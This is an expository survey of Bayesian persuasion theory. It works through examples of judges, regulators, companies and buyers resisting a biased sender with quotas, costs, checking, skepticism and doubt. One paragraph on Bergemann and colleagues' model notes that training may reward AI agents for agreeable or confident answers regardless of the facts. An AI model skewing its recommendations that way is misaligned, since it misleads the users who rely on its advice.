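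If the prosecutor does not care whom the judge convicts, as in the original example, he has no reason to make the swap, because he gets 45 convictions with either scheme. Under the old scheme, the judge is still right only 70% of the time. The theorem covers this case only by assuming that he breaks ties in her favor. Conservatism protects the judge without that assumption, because a judge with α = 0.5 won't convict anyone until the report makes guilt 70% likely.

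Su and colleagues use a two-state example to show that limits can hurt a receiver when the sender prefers her to act in the wrong state. The loss in their example is tiny, and it arises only because their sender stops at a posterior of 1/2 although the receiver would act slightly below that. If he goes down to her exact threshold, she gets 3/4 with or without the limit. But a floor on convictions shows that their conclusion is right. Suppose the judge must convict at least 20 defendants in a hundred, and the sender wants wrong verdicts. He tells her nothing, so she convicts 20 people at random and is right 62% of the time, instead of 70% without the floor.

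With three states, a limit can backfire even when the sender is partially aligned. In Su and colleagues' counterexample, the states are equally likely and each has a matching action. Action 1 earns the sender 10 in states 1 and 2, action 2 earns the sender 2 in states 2 and 3, and action 3 earns the sender 1 in state 3. The sender earns nothing otherwise. The receiver earns 4 if her action matches state 1, and 3 if it matches state 2 or state 3. She earns 2 from action 1 in state 2, and 1 from action 3 in state 2 or action 2 in state 3.

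If the receiver can act freely, the sender recommends action 1 in states 1 and 2 and reveals state 3, and she earns 3 on average. If she can take action 1 at most half the time, the sender can no longer recommend it every time the state is 2. He pools the remaining state 2 cases with half of the state 3 cases to get her to take action 2. She now fails to recognise state 3 half the time, and her average payoff falls to 17/6, or about 2.83.

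The limit forces the sender to reveal more about one choice, but it can also let him reveal less about another. Su and colleagues say that the result holds again with three states if the sender ranks the actions the same way in every state and the receiver's worse mistake is the one that favors the sender. The counterexample violates both conditions. Su and colleagues consider the conditions restrictive and omit the proof.

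### Paying a price for giving in

In *Resisting persuasion*, Tsakas, Tsakas and Xefteris (2021) ask whether a receiver who faces no outside limit can gain by committing to bear a cost whenever she takes the sender's preferred action. They find that a certain cost cannot help her but a random one can, and that the best random cost leads the sender to disclose everything.

In an earlier working paper, Tsakas, Tsakas and Xefteris (2017) give an example in which a regulator must decide whether to keep an industry's reduced tax rate. She wants to keep it only if the firms would otherwise move abroad, which has a probability of 0.30. A group of lobbyists wants to keep it regardless and chooses what kind of study to commission. The regulator earns 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, so the problem has the same structure as the judge and prosecutor example.

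Before the lobbyists commission the study, she can publicly promise to end the tax break. She would then lose some credibility by keeping it. If that loss is c, she keeps the tax break only when the probability that the firms would leave is at least (1 + c)/2. A loss of 0.4 raises her target posterior from 0.50 to 0.70, and the share of correct decisions rises to 87%, as it does for a judge with α = 0.5. But she keeps the tax break 43% of the time and loses 0.4 each time, which lowers her payoff by 0.17, to 0.70.

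The outcome is the same for any cost up to 1 that the lobbyists know for certain. They design the study so that she is exactly indifferent between keeping and ending the tax break after a favourable result, once the cost is included. Her payoff is therefore 0.70, the same as if she ended the tax break every time.

A random cost prevents them from doing this. Suppose she asks for legal advice that will arrive after the lobbyists have designed the study, and there is an even chance that the lawyers will object. If they do, keeping the tax break costs her 1. The usual study comes out favourable 60% of the time but would persuade her only if the lawyers did not object, so the lobbyists would succeed 30% of the time. A fully revealing study would be favourable only 30% of the time, but it would persuade her whatever the lawyers said. The two studies serve the lobbyists equally well, and Tsakas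 and colleagues assume that they then choose the one she prefers.

She now makes every decision correctly. She keeps the tax break 30% of the time and pays the cost in half of those cases, so her payoff is 0.85. Her gain comes from the cases where the lawyers don't object, because there she has a study strong enough to overcome a cost she doesn't have to pay.

She can do better still by making the cost random. Under the best distribution, the cost is zero half the time and otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A study strong enough to overcome costs up to c is favourable with probability 0.60/(1 + c), and the cost is at most c with probability (1 + c)/2. The lobbyists' chance of success is the product of the two, which is 0.30 for every c, so they gain nothing by choosing a weaker study. Her average cost per favourable result is only 1/4.

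| Cost of keeping the tax break | Correct decisions per 100 | Average cost borne | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 for certain | 87.1 | 0.171 | 0.70 |
| 1 for certain | 100 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 100 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Best random cost | 100 | 0.075 | 0.925 |

If the lobbyists learned the lawyers' answer before designing the study, they could tailor the study to the actual cost, and the regulator's payoff would fall back to 0.70. She also needs a source of uncertainty that she can arrange but can't control afterwards. Legal advice and referendums might work, though it is hard to see how a regulator could get the odds exactly right.

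A regulator's commitment can be worthwhile for other people even when she is certain to bear a loss. The table includes her lost credibility as a loss to her, but the public cares about the tax decision. If she has staked her career on ending the tax break, she makes perfect decisions for the public and bears the whole loss herself.

### Fixed decision rules

Some receivers can go further and commit, before the sender acts, to a rule for responding to any scheme he might choose. Bergemann, Gan and Li (2026) study such a receiver in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*. Their sender cares about the receiver's payoff but is also biased towards some actions. This bias does not depend on the state and can be arbitrarily large.

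If the receiver knows what the sender wants and what he can find out, a threat works. She names the scheme she wants, and if he chooses another, she takes the action his bias favors least. Bergemann and colleagues call this rule "shoot-the-agent". A quota on how often she will take each action works equally well. She then uses his messages only to decide which cases get which action. The sender's bias concerns only how often she takes each action, which the quota fixes. He can still influence how well her actions fit the facts, and they both care about that, so he gives her the best information he has.

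Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge commits to convicting exactly 30. A prosecutor who cares at all about correct verdicts then reveals everything, however much he likes convictions. But suppose his best test flags all 30 guilty defendants and 10 innocent ones. A judge who has threatened to acquit everyone unless he reveals exactly who is guilty must then acquit everyone, and she is right 70% of the time. With the quota, she convicts 30 of the 40 flagged defendants and is right 85% of the time. She would be right 90% of the time if she could convict everyone this test flags, but then he would have reason to make it less informative. If he has no test, the quota makes her convict 30 people at random, and she is right only 58% of the time.

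Bergemann and colleagues look for the receiver's best rule when she knows neither the sender's bias nor his capabilities. They measure a rule by its largest possible regret, the gap between what she gets and what she could have got if she had known both. Some quota always minimises this worst-case regret. If her conviction rate depends on the sender's choice of scheme, a sufficiently biased sender has a reason to choose a worse one.

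The guarantee is weaker against the original prosecutor, who cares only about the number of convictions. A quota leaves him indifferent among all his schemes. If he breaks ties against the judge, her best quota is the one that suits the least informative scheme he might use. If that scheme gives her no information, her best quota is zero convictions, and she is back at 70%. The same happens if his bias can vary with the state in any way.

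Bergemann and colleagues apply their model to people who rely on AI agents for recommendations. Training may reward an agent for agreeable or confident answers regardless of the facts, and the user may not know how strong that reward is. A user who commits to approving, say, 5% of flagged transactions leaves the agent nothing to gain by pushing for more approvals. This approach suits biases about how often the user says yes. Their main model does not cover agents that have a stronger incentive to mislead in some states than in others.

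### The option to check

A receiver might also be able to check the facts for herself. In *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, Matysková and Montes (2021) let her buy more information after she hears the sender's message and before she acts, and more precise information costs more. They show that there is always an equilibrium in which she buys nothing, because the sender can supply for free whatever she would have bought. But he still has to leave her sure enough that checking isn't worth the expense, so a lower cost of information never helps him and may hurt him.

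With two states and two actions, the option to check the facts at a cost can only help the receiver, provided the sender benefits from persuading her at all. Suppose a correct verdict is worth 1 to the judge, and learning the truth for certain would cost her about 0.69 when guilt and innocence are equally likely. Under the most common cost formula in this literature, which is based on entropy, she convicts without checking only if guilt is at least 73% likely. The prosecutor has to provide evidence strong enough to reach that threshold, so she gets 89% of verdicts right without checking anything herself.

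When the receiver has more actions to choose from, the option to check can hurt her. Matysková and Montes give an example in which the state is either −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the receiver chooses a whole number from −2 to 2. She would like to choose twice the state, while the sender would like her to match it. If he told her the state, she would always choose −2 or 2, so he keeps her uncertain enough to choose −1 or 1.

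The persuader and the receiver each lose the square of the distance between her choice and their own ideal. If she cannot check, he makes her 87.5% sure of the direction, and her average loss is 2. A receiver who was that sure and could check would want to know more, and what she learned might lead her to an extreme choice. So when checking becomes possible, he tells her less. In one of the paper's plotted cases, where the cost of checking is moderately high, the model's conditions imply that he makes her only about 84% sure, and her loss rises to about 2.25. As the cost falls, her loss keeps rising, to about 2.7. Eventually the cost is so low that he cannot keep her at a moderate choice, so he tells her everything and her loss falls to zero.

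The receiver in this example would do better if she could credibly give up a moderately expensive way of checking. The sender would tell her everything if her ideal were the moderate choice and his were the extreme one, because more information would then never move her further than he wanted.

### Whether the sender expects it to last

Except for checking, all these forms of resistance help the judge only by changing what the prosecutor sends. If he doesn't know about them, he uses his usual scheme, in which a "guilty" report means a 50% chance of guilt. A judge who has secretly made convictions costly to herself then acquits everyone. A judge with a secret ceiling of 45 convicts 45 of the 60 defendants the prosecutor reports as guilty, chosen at random. Both are right 70% of the time. The option to check helps the judge even when the prosecutor doesn't expect it, because she can use it.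 With the costs above, her payoff after checking costs is about 0.77, compared with 0.89 when he expects it.

The sender must also believe that the receiver will follow through on her resistance. Some forms of resistance are credible on their own. A judge who can check easily will do so if the evidence is thin, a regulator who would lose her credibility will hesitate, and a committee with money for one interview can't hold two. But a quota that a judge sets for herself and nobody enforces is easy to abandon. If the prosecutor ignores it and sends 58 reports that each make guilt 51% likely, the judge does better by convicting all 58. Su and colleagues point out that a receiver might also invent a limit to make the sender talk. They do not work out what happens when senders suspect this, but a sender who thinks the limit is invented has little reason to change what he writes.

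An accidental bias serves the same purpose as a commitment. The conservative judge keeps to her higher standard of proof without having to resist temptation or be held to a promise. She also keeps everything she gains, while the regulator with a certain cost of 0.4, who has the same target posterior of 0.70, loses her entire gain to that cost.

But the prosecutor has to know about the bias, which is harder to see than a policy. A judge can publish a quota, but if she tells prosecutors that she is hard to convince, they should give the claim little weight, because an ordinary judge would have every reason to say the same. A policy is also easier to fit to the problem. The judge can set her quota at 30 because 30% of defendants are guilty, whereas nothing brings α close to its best value of 2/7. She can also drop the quota when she deals with an honest source, which she can't do with her conservatism.

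A chosen policy becomes more believable when the same parties meet repeatedly. Lin and colleagues suggest that a receiver might refuse to cooperate for a while to push the sender to be more honest later. A Bayesian judge with many cases ahead of her could therefore acquit defendants who are 55% likely to be guilty, and prosecutors could learn to expect it. She has no such reason to acquit in a single case, so a bias has its greatest advantage over a policy when the parties meet only once. But that is also when the prosecutor has the least chance to find out that she is biased.

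## Skepticism: pessimistic priors and suspicion of silence

A judge who gives evidence its full weight and has no policy of resistance can still be hard to convince, because she may start out thinking guilt less likely than it is. A skeptic in this sense has too low a prior for the claim the sender wants her to accept, but she updates by Bayes' rule and trusts the sender to follow his signaling scheme. People also call someone skeptical who treats silence as a bad sign. That suspicion is often correct reasoning, and it protects her for a different reason.

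### Starting from too low a prior

Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, give a formula that links the posteriors of two people who see the same message but started from different priors. They assume that both people understand how the scheme works and that both give every state some positive probability. For each state, let r be the receiver's prior divided by the sender's prior. Then

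receiver's posterior = (sender's posterior × r) / (sum over all states of sender's posterior × r)

The prosecutor and the judge each update by multiplying their prior on a state by the probability of the message in that state. They agree on that probability, so their posteriors differ only by the ratio of their priors. A prosecutor who knows the judge's prior can therefore work out her belief from the correct posterior alone, whichever test produced it.

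With two states, the formula is simplest in odds. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty and the prosecutor knows this, but the judge's prior is 0.20. The correct odds of guilt are 3 to 7 and hers are 1 to 4. Her odds are 7/12 of the correct odds, and they stay at that ratio after every message. She convicts once her odds are even, so the correct odds must be at least 12 to 7. Her target posterior is therefore 12/19, or about 0.63.

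The prosecutor still reports every guilty defendant as guilty. The judge believes that 20 of every 100 defendants are guilty and 80 are innocent, so she will convict on a "guilty" report as long as no more than 20 of those 80 receive one. He can therefore report a quarter of innocent defendants as guilty, compared with 3/7 when her prior is correct.

| Judge's prior of guilt | Target posterior | Convicted per 100 | Innocent but convicted | Correct verdicts |
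|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (correct) | 0.50 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.20 | 0.63 | 47.5 | 17.5 | 82.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.79 | 37.8 | 7.8 | 92.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 33.7 | 3.7 | 96.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 30.7 | 0.7 | 99.3 |
| 0 | Out of reach | 0 | 0 | 70 |

Like the conservative judge, she sees no benefit in the reports. With a prior of 0.20, she expects to get 80% of verdicts right with or without them.

The judge also expects 40 "guilty" reports in every hundred cases, but 47 or 48 will arrive. Alonso and Câmara show that a message moves the receiver proportionally further if it surprises her more than it surprises the sender. A "guilty" report multiplies the judge's belief in guilt by 2.5, from 0.20 to 0.50, but multiplies the correct probability by only 2.1. A judge who kept count over many cases might notice the extra reports, conclude that her prior was too low, and correct it, which would remove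 her protection.

### Why proof still convinces her

A pessimistic judge with a prior of about 0.155 has a target posterior of 0.70, the same as a conservative judge with α = 0.5. The prosecutor uses the same scheme against both, and they reach the same verdicts. But proof of guilt never fully convinces a conservative judge, and a conservative enough judge acquits despite it. A pessimistic judge becomes certain of guilt, however low her prior was, because she updates by Bayes' rule and the evidence could not have occurred if the defendant were innocent.

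Her accuracy therefore keeps rising as her prior falls, and drops back to 70% only when the prior is exactly zero. No evidence can then change her belief, because zero multiplied by any likelihood is zero. Alonso and Câmara exclude this case by assumption.

There is no sudden drop only if the prosecutor can get perfect evidence. Alonso and Câmara let the sender choose any experiment at no cost, but real tests make mistakes. If the prosecutor's best test wrongly flags 5% of innocent defendants, he can't persuade a judge whose prior is below about 0.048, so she acquits everyone. A judge with a prior of 0.05 gets 96% of verdicts right.

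Pessimism can also help when conservatism does not. Suppose 60% of defendants are guilty. A Bayesian judge would convict everyone without evidence, so the prosecutor provides none, and she is right 60% of the time. A conservative judge with the same prior does no better, because the prosecutor still has no need to persuade her. But if the judge wrongly puts the prior at 40%, the prosecutor has to persuade her, and he can report at most two thirds of innocent defendants as guilty. She is then right 73% of the time. Her mistake helps only because the prosecutor wants to change her mind, since without his evidence she would acquit everyone and be right only 40% of the time.

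### Whether the skeptic is the one who is wrong

These gains assume that the prosecutor's figure of 30% is correct. If the judge's 20% is correct, she is an ordinary Bayesian, the prosecutor is too optimistic about his cases, and his reports leave her accuracy at 80%, the same as without them. Alonso and Câmara take no position on whose prior is right. They study what the sender chooses to reveal, and for that it is enough to know what each side believes.

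Alonso and Câmara also identify a reason to inform skeptics that does not exist when both sides share a prior. Suppose a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project, and the bureaucrat's effort is proportional to the benefit he expects from it. If they share a prior, no pilot study can raise his effort on average, because the average of his possible expectations after the study must equal his expectation before it. If he is a skeptic, the politician expects the evidence to move him towards the politician's view. A fully revealing pilot is then better for the politician than no pilot, although Alonso and Câmara find that a less revealing one is often better still.

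They illustrate this with the Behavioural Insights Team, which British prime minister David Cameron created in 2010 to test policies in small trials before the government introduced them widely. Governments had previously tried to impose new ideas on officials without much evidence. The team's chief executive, David Halpern, said trials worked better on senior civil servants who had seen many ideas come and go because "permanent secretaries can read a graph pretty well".

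### Overlooking a connection between two facts

A receiver can know how common each of two facts is and still misjudge how often they occur together. In *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews*, Senkov and Kerman (2025) study a receiver who treats two related facts as independent.

In their example, a company deciding whether to continue with a new factory asks a sustainability consultant for a recommendation. The company cares only whether the project is profitable, and the consultant cares only whether it is sustainable. Each gets a payoff of 1 if the decision suits them and 0 if not.

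| Project | Correct probability | Company's belief | Who wants to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable and profitable | 0.15 | 0.105 | Both |
| Unsustainable and loss-making | 0.50 | 0.455 | Neither |
| Sustainable but loss-making | 0.20 | 0.245 | Consultant only |
| Unsustainable but profitable | 0.15 | 0.195 | Company only |

Suppose first that the company knows the correct probabilities. If the consultant recommended exactly the sustainable projects, the company would ignore him, because only 43% of them are profitable. He therefore also recommends a third of the projects that are unsustainable but profitable. Half of the projects he recommends are then profitable, which is just enough for the company to follow his advice. It makes the right decision 70% of the time, the same as if it stopped every project, and the consultant gets the decision he wants 95% of the time.

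A company that overlooks the connection between sustainability and profitability knows that 35% of projects are sustainable and 30% are profitable, but it multiplies the two figures to estimate how many are both. It therefore thinks a sustainable project is no more likely than any other to make money. To persuade it, the consultant must recommend 72% of the unsustainable but profitable projects. The company's accuracy rises to 75.8%, and the consultant's success rate falls to 89.2%.

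The consultant could have dropped some sustainable loss-makers from his recommendations instead. But the company overestimates the unsustainable profitable projects by 30% and the sustainable loss-making ones by only 22.5%, so adding the profitable projects lets him satisfy it while giving up less.

Senkov and Kerman prove that the company gains from its error if and only if it underestimates how likely the states of shared interest are. In the example, sustainable projects tend to be profitable, and a company that overlooks this underestimates how often the consultant agrees with it. The probability it assigns is 0.045 too low for each of the two kinds of project on which they agree and 0.045 too high for each kind on which they disagree. When they disagree, every decision suits exactly one of them, so any gain to the company is a loss to the consultant.

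The same error does harm if sustainable projects tend to lose money. Suppose that 35% of projects are still sustainable and 30% profitable, but only 5% are both. A company that knew this would still be right 70% of the time under the consultant's best scheme. A company that overlooks the connection thinks 30% of sustainable projects are profitable, when the true figure is 14%. The consultant can then recommend only sustainable projects, including all the profitable ones and 43% of those that lose money. The company thinks half of the recommended projects are profitable, but only 28% are. It makes the right decision 62% of the time, compared with 70% if it had ignored him and stopped every project.

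The pessimistic judge fits the same pattern, since guilt is the state in which she and the prosecutor both want a conviction. Senkov and Kerman prove that lowering the receiver's prior for such a state makes persuasion harder, because the sender has to match his recommendations more closely to her interests.

### When the sender can hide evidence but not forge it

In the examples so far, the sender commits to a scheme before he knows the state. But often he already knows the facts when he decides what to show. A firm can publish its test results or withhold them, but it can't publish results it doesn't have. Economists call this setting verifiable disclosure.

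Suppose a sender sees a whole number from 1 to 5 and wants the receiver to guess as high as possible, while she wants to guess correctly. He can name any run of consecutive numbers that includes the true one. If he tells her that the number is "3, 4 or 5", she can reason as follows:

- A sender with a 5 could have proved it, and no vaguer message would get him a higher guess. She rules out 5.
- With 5 ruled out, the vague message can get him a guess of 4 at most. A sender with a 4 could have proved that too, so she rules out 4.
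- Only 3 remains.

She can treat any vague message this way, each time concluding that the number is the lowest the message allows. If the sender reveals nothing, she concludes that he has a 1. He can't gain from being vague, so the receiver always learns the number. Economists call this result "unraveling", and it dates to 1981 papers by Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman. By the same logic, a student whose reference places her "in the top ten" probably came tenth.

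Suppose the prosecutor knows which defendants are guilty, can prove their guilt, and makes no commitment in advance. He proves guilt in all 30 guilty cases. The judge treats silence as a sign of innocence and gets every verdict right, compared with 70% when the prosecutor can commit to a scheme.

In equilibrium, senders who stay vague have the worst number their message allows, so the judge's suspicion is correct rather than biased. Suspicion of silence gives her an advantage over a trusting receiver but not over a Bayesian, who is just as suspicious.

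### Too much suspicion

Assuming the worst is a mistake if the sender may have nothing to show. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, defines what it means for one receiver to expect the sender to have more evidence than another receiver does, and proves that this is exactly the condition for her to respond less favourably to every message, whatever her preferences.

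For example, suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a firm that has a test result publishes it only if it is favourable. If half of firms have results, a buyer who sees nothing should put the chance of a good product at 1/3. If 90% have results, she should put it at 1/11, because the firm is then more likely to be hiding a bad result.

A pessimistic judge gains from her error because the prosecutor has to tell her more. A buyer who exaggerates how much firms know also draws out more evidence, but it doesn't help her. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, half of firms can prove theirs, and every firm wants the buyer's estimate to be high. Her loss is the square of the gap between her estimate and the true quality. A firm with proof shows it whenever its quality is above what she would assume from silence.

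| Buyer's view of silent firms | Estimate after silence | Quality at which firms disclose | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the possibility of hiding | 0.50 | Above 0.50 | 0.063 |
| Correct | 0.41 | Above 0.41 | 0.057 |
| Thinks 90% have proof | 0.24 | Above 0.24 | 0.078 |

The overly suspicious buyer gets more disclosures than any other buyer in the table, yet her loss is the largest. The extra disclosures she gets by being a little more suspicious come from firms whose quality is close to her estimate, so they barely improve it. Meanwhile, she misjudges every firm that has no proof to show. With this loss function, any error in her estimate, in either direction, increases her loss.

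The pessimistic judge avoids that loss because the prosecutor tailors his reports to her, making each "guilty" report strong enough to overcome her low prior. She therefore reaches the right verdict given the evidence she sees. But a firm with no evidence can't make up for a buyer's excessive suspicion.

### Choosing what to show

A sender with many pieces of evidence can mislead without staying silent. Suppose each trial of a useless drug has an even chance of a favourable result. A firm that ran three trials would get three favourable results 12.5% of the time, while a firm that ran ten would have at least three to show about 95% of the time. A regulator who sees three favourable trials therefore needs to know how many trials the firm ran in total.

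In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) test this kind of communication in an experiment where the sender chooses evidence from a larger pool. The design separates the effect of selecting favourable evidence from the effect of concealing evidence, and the results confirm the theory's main qualitative predictions. Suspicion of silence is not enough to protect the receiver from such a sender, because she also has to discount the evidence he shows her.

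### How people read silence

In experiments, receivers often trust silence too much. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough about what senders had left out unless they got repeated feedback. Senders exploited this by basing how much they withheld on how they expected receivers to respond, and their expectations were right on average.

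Outside information can make that weakness worse. *When Public Signals Backfire*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, studies receivers who are partly naive about silence and also see a public signal related to what the sender knows. A favourable signal makes them read silence more generously, so the sender has less reason to disclose. In a laboratory experiment, senders disclosed less as the signal became more favourable, and receivers' guesses after silence rose towards it. The signal can leave receivers less informed than no signal would, and the loss is greatest when it is moderately related to the truth.

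People may also be suspicious only when it suits them. For *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet (2022) ran an online experiment with 464 participants from a Berlin laboratory's subject pool and analysed 200 of the receivers. Everyone first took a 15-puzzle intelligence test. Each receiver then played ten games with randomly changing partners and no feedback. The games used the numbers 1 to 5 and the kind of vague but truthful messages described above.

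For some receivers, the number was their own rank on the test in a group of five, with 1 the best, and for others it was a rank with no personal meaning. Hagenbach and Saucet also varied whether senders earned more from high guesses or low ones. If the sender wanted a low guess, a suspicious receiver should assume the highest number the message allowed, which meant accepting a poor test rank. If the sender wanted a high guess, the receiver should assume the lowest number allowed, which meant a good rank. Senders saw the number only as a "secret number", so they had no reason to spare anyone's feelings.

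Hagenbach and Saucet scored each guess that followed a vague message on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 was the fully suspicious guess and 0.5 was the middle of the range.

| What suspicion implied | Average score, meaningless rank | Average score, own test rank |
|---|---|---|
| A poor rank | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| A good rank | 0.64 | 0.69 |

The fall from 0.58 to 0.47 was statistically significant, but the rise from 0.64 to 0.69 was not. When suspicion implied a poor rank, the average receiver made about five out of ten guesses on the suspicious side of the middle if the rank was meaningless, and about four if the rank was her own. Receivers were least suspicious when suspicion implied the most unpleasant conclusion. Confidence does not seem to explain the result, because Hagenbach and Saucet measured how well receivers had expected to perform and found that confident receivers did not account for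 it.

About 70% of the time, senders named exactly the range from the true number to the end of the scale toward which they wanted to push the receiver's guess. A receiver who always assumed the worst would have been exactly right in all of those games. Receivers understood that senders couldn't lie, since 98% of guesses fell within the range the message allowed. Those who had solved more of the puzzles were more suspicious on average, so some of the shortfall in suspicion probably reflects the difficulty of the reasoning. But difficulty can't explain why receivers made the same kind of inference less often when it was unwelcome.

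In the published version, Hagenbach and Saucet propose two models of how this might happen. In one, the receiver works out the suspicious conclusion and then shifts her belief towards what she would like to be true. In the other, she reasons one step at a time, and how many steps she takes depends on whether she likes the conclusions they lead to. In both models, a sender can hide more from her when the generous reading of his silence is also the one she would like to be true.

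## Ignoring the sender's commitment

A receiver can start from the correct prior and weigh evidence properly, yet still misjudge the sender because she doesn't believe his promise. The prosecutor has committed to his scheme, but the judge thinks he may be free to report whatever he likes. She would be right to ignore him if he were free, but he isn't, so her doubt is an error. Even so, a moderate amount of doubt makes her verdicts more accurate.

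### The judge who doubts the promise

Suppose the judge thinks that the prosecutor follows his announced scheme with probability λ and otherwise reports "guilty" whatever the truth. In fact he always follows the scheme, and he knows about her doubt.

If λ = 0.8, she thinks the report is worthless in 20 of every 100 cases. Those 20 cases include 14 innocent defendants, all with "guilty" reports. She convicts only if "guilty" reports cover no more innocent defendants than guilty ones. There are 30 guilty defendants, so the reports can cover 16 more innocent ones, who must come from the 56 innocent defendants in the cases she trusts. The prosecutor can therefore report 16/56, or 2/7, of innocent defendants as guilty. For any λ, the same reasoning gives

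largest share of innocent defendants reported as guilty = 1 − (4/7)/λ

Since he keeps his promise in every case, he applies that share to all 70 innocent defendants. At λ = 0.8 the judge wrongly convicts 20 of them and gets 80 verdicts right.

| Belief in the promise, λ | Share of innocents he can report as guilty | Correct verdicts per 100 if he keeps his promise | Correct verdicts per 100 if her doubt is accurate |
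|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 70 | 70 |
| 0.9 | 37% | 74.4 | 70 |
| 0.8 | 29% | 80 | 70 |
| 0.7 | 18% | 87.1 | 70 |
| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 0% | 100 | 70 |
| Below 4/7 | He cannot persuade her | 70 | 70 |

At λ = 4/7, the cases she distrusts already contain 30 innocent defendants, so the prosecutor has to disclose everything. Below 4/7, even full disclosure can't persuade her to convict, so she acquits everyone.

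The doubting judge's accuracy figures follow the same pattern as the conservative judge's, but she discounts only the reports that suit the prosecutor. She fully believes an "innocent" report, because a cheating prosecutor would never send one. Her belief after a "guilty" report is a weighted average of her prior and the Bayesian posterior. The argument for the conservative receiver therefore applies to her too, so the messages can never leave her worse off than if she had received none.

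If this judge disbelieves every message, she still does as well as a Bayesian, since both are right 70% of the time. But total disbelief hurts a receiver who would have gained from the messages. In the three-action problem described earlier, she would get 0 instead of a Bayesian's 0.3.

The judge's doubt also has to apply to any wording that gets a conviction. If she thought a cheating prosecutor would only say "guilty", the real prosecutor could announce a scheme that uses "probably guilty" instead. She would believe that report completely, and he would again get 60 convictions in a hundred.

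### When the doubt is justified

The last column of the table shows what happens if the judge's doubt is accurate and the prosecutor really does tamper with a share 1 − λ of the reports. At λ = 0.8, his official scheme still reports only 2/7 of innocent defendants as guilty. The judge therefore convicts 16 innocent people in the untampered cases and 14 in the tampered ones. The total of 30 is the same as if she trusted the prosecutor and he did not tamper. Her doubt makes the official scheme more accurate, but the tampering cancels the improvement. If her doubt is mistaken, the prosecutor has to compensate for tampering that never happens, so she keeps the benefit of the more accurate scheme.

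A judge who trusts a tamperable report does worse than either. If the prosecutor tampers with 20% of reports but she believes his promise completely, he announces his usual scheme. She then convicts 38 innocent defendants in every 100 cases and is right 62% of the time.

Justified doubt can help other receivers. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) gives the example of a head of state who wants a firm to invest in his country. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. A large investment earns the firm 1 in a good economy and −1 in a bad one, while a small investment earns it 3/4 in a good economy and −1/4 in a bad one. The firm invests heavily if it thinks a good economy is at least 75% likely, and not at all if it thinks a good economy is less than 25% likely. A large investment is worth 2 to the leader and a small one is worth 1. He has the central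 bank publish a report. The bank's credibility is the probability that it carries out the report as announced. If it doesn't, the leader picks the message himself, and the firm can't tell which has happened.

If the bank is fully credible, the leader's best report moves the firm's belief to either 75% or 25%, equally often. The firm makes a large investment after good news and a small one after bad news. Its average profit is 1/4, the same as it would earn by making a small investment with no report.

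If credibility is 2/3, that report would no longer persuade the firm to invest heavily, so the leader does best by commissioning a fully revealing report. He still sends good news whenever he can interfere, so good news arrives two thirds of the time, and the economy is then good with a probability of exactly 75%. Bad news now proves that the economy is bad, and the firm doesn't invest. The firm's profit rises to 1/3.

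The firm gains only when the bank's credibility is between 2/3 and 3/4, where the firm's profit equals one minus that credibility. Above 3/4, the leader can offset the interference with a more honest official report, and neither side's payoff changes. Below 2/3, even a fully revealing report can't persuade the firm to invest heavily, so the leader tells it nothing. The firm's profit then falls back to 1/4, and the leader's payoff drops suddenly from 4/3 to 1.

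Lower credibility helps the firm but not the judge because, under full credibility, the leader's bad news hides information and the prosecutor's does not. The leader's bad news leaves the firm believing there is a 25% chance that the economy is good, so the firm never learns for certain that it is bad. When his credibility falls, he conceals less in order to keep his good news believable. The prosecutor's "innocent" report already proves innocence, so he has nothing more to reveal in it. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that receivers can gain from lower credibility, at least for some priors, in nearly every problem where the sender's best scheme hides something in its bad news.

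Doubt may also be unjustified even when nobody audits individual reports. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) considers a sender who can secretly replace his scheme, but only with one that sends each message just as often, because the receiver can observe the overall frequencies. Suppose the judge can see that 60% of the prosecutor's reports say "guilty". He could swap one defendant's report for another's, but he would gain nothing because he only cares how many people she convicts. With λ = 0.8, a doubting judge expects 60 "guilty" reports in a hundred cases but receives only 50. Keeping count could therefore correct her error, and she would then lose her protection, as the pessimistic judge would.

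### Secret tests

A sender may honestly report the study he promised but also run others that he never mentions. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a sender who commits to one public experiment, can then run more in private, and shows only the results he likes. Their main example is drug companies, and they cite a finding that companies reported results to the US drug regulator within the required year for only about 41% of the trials due in 2018 and 2019.

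In their example, the receiver chooses action 0, 2 or 3, and the sender's payoff equals her action. She chooses 0 if she thinks the good state is less than 1/3 likely, 3 if she thinks it is more than 2/3 likely, and 2 in between. Suppose the good state has a prior probability of 0.2. With full commitment, the sender's best experiment leaves her belief that the state is good at either 0 or 1/3. At 1/3 she takes action 2, but he would like to run a second, conclusive test and show her the result only if it is favourable. That would raise her action to 3 in the good state and leave it at 2 in the bad one.

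A receiver who knows this should worry when he shows her no second test. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that he ran one, his silence lowers her belief from 0.33 to 0.31, and she takes action 0. He can offset this with little loss of payoff by making the public experiment slightly stronger, so that it brings her belief to 0.36 before she allows for the silence. But Dai and colleagues prove that if she is uncertain enough about how many tests he can run, he can't get his full-commitment payoff in any equilibrium. The result depends on her uncertainty, because if she knew that he could run exactly five extra tests, he could run five meaningless ones and show her all the results to prove that he had hidden nothing.

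The judge has no such reason for doubt. After a "guilty" report the prosecutor already has his conviction, and after an "innocent" report no further test could get him one. Dai and colleagues find that, because he has no use for secret tests, the prosecutor can still get his full-commitment payoff in some equilibrium, whatever the judge believes about how many tests he could run.

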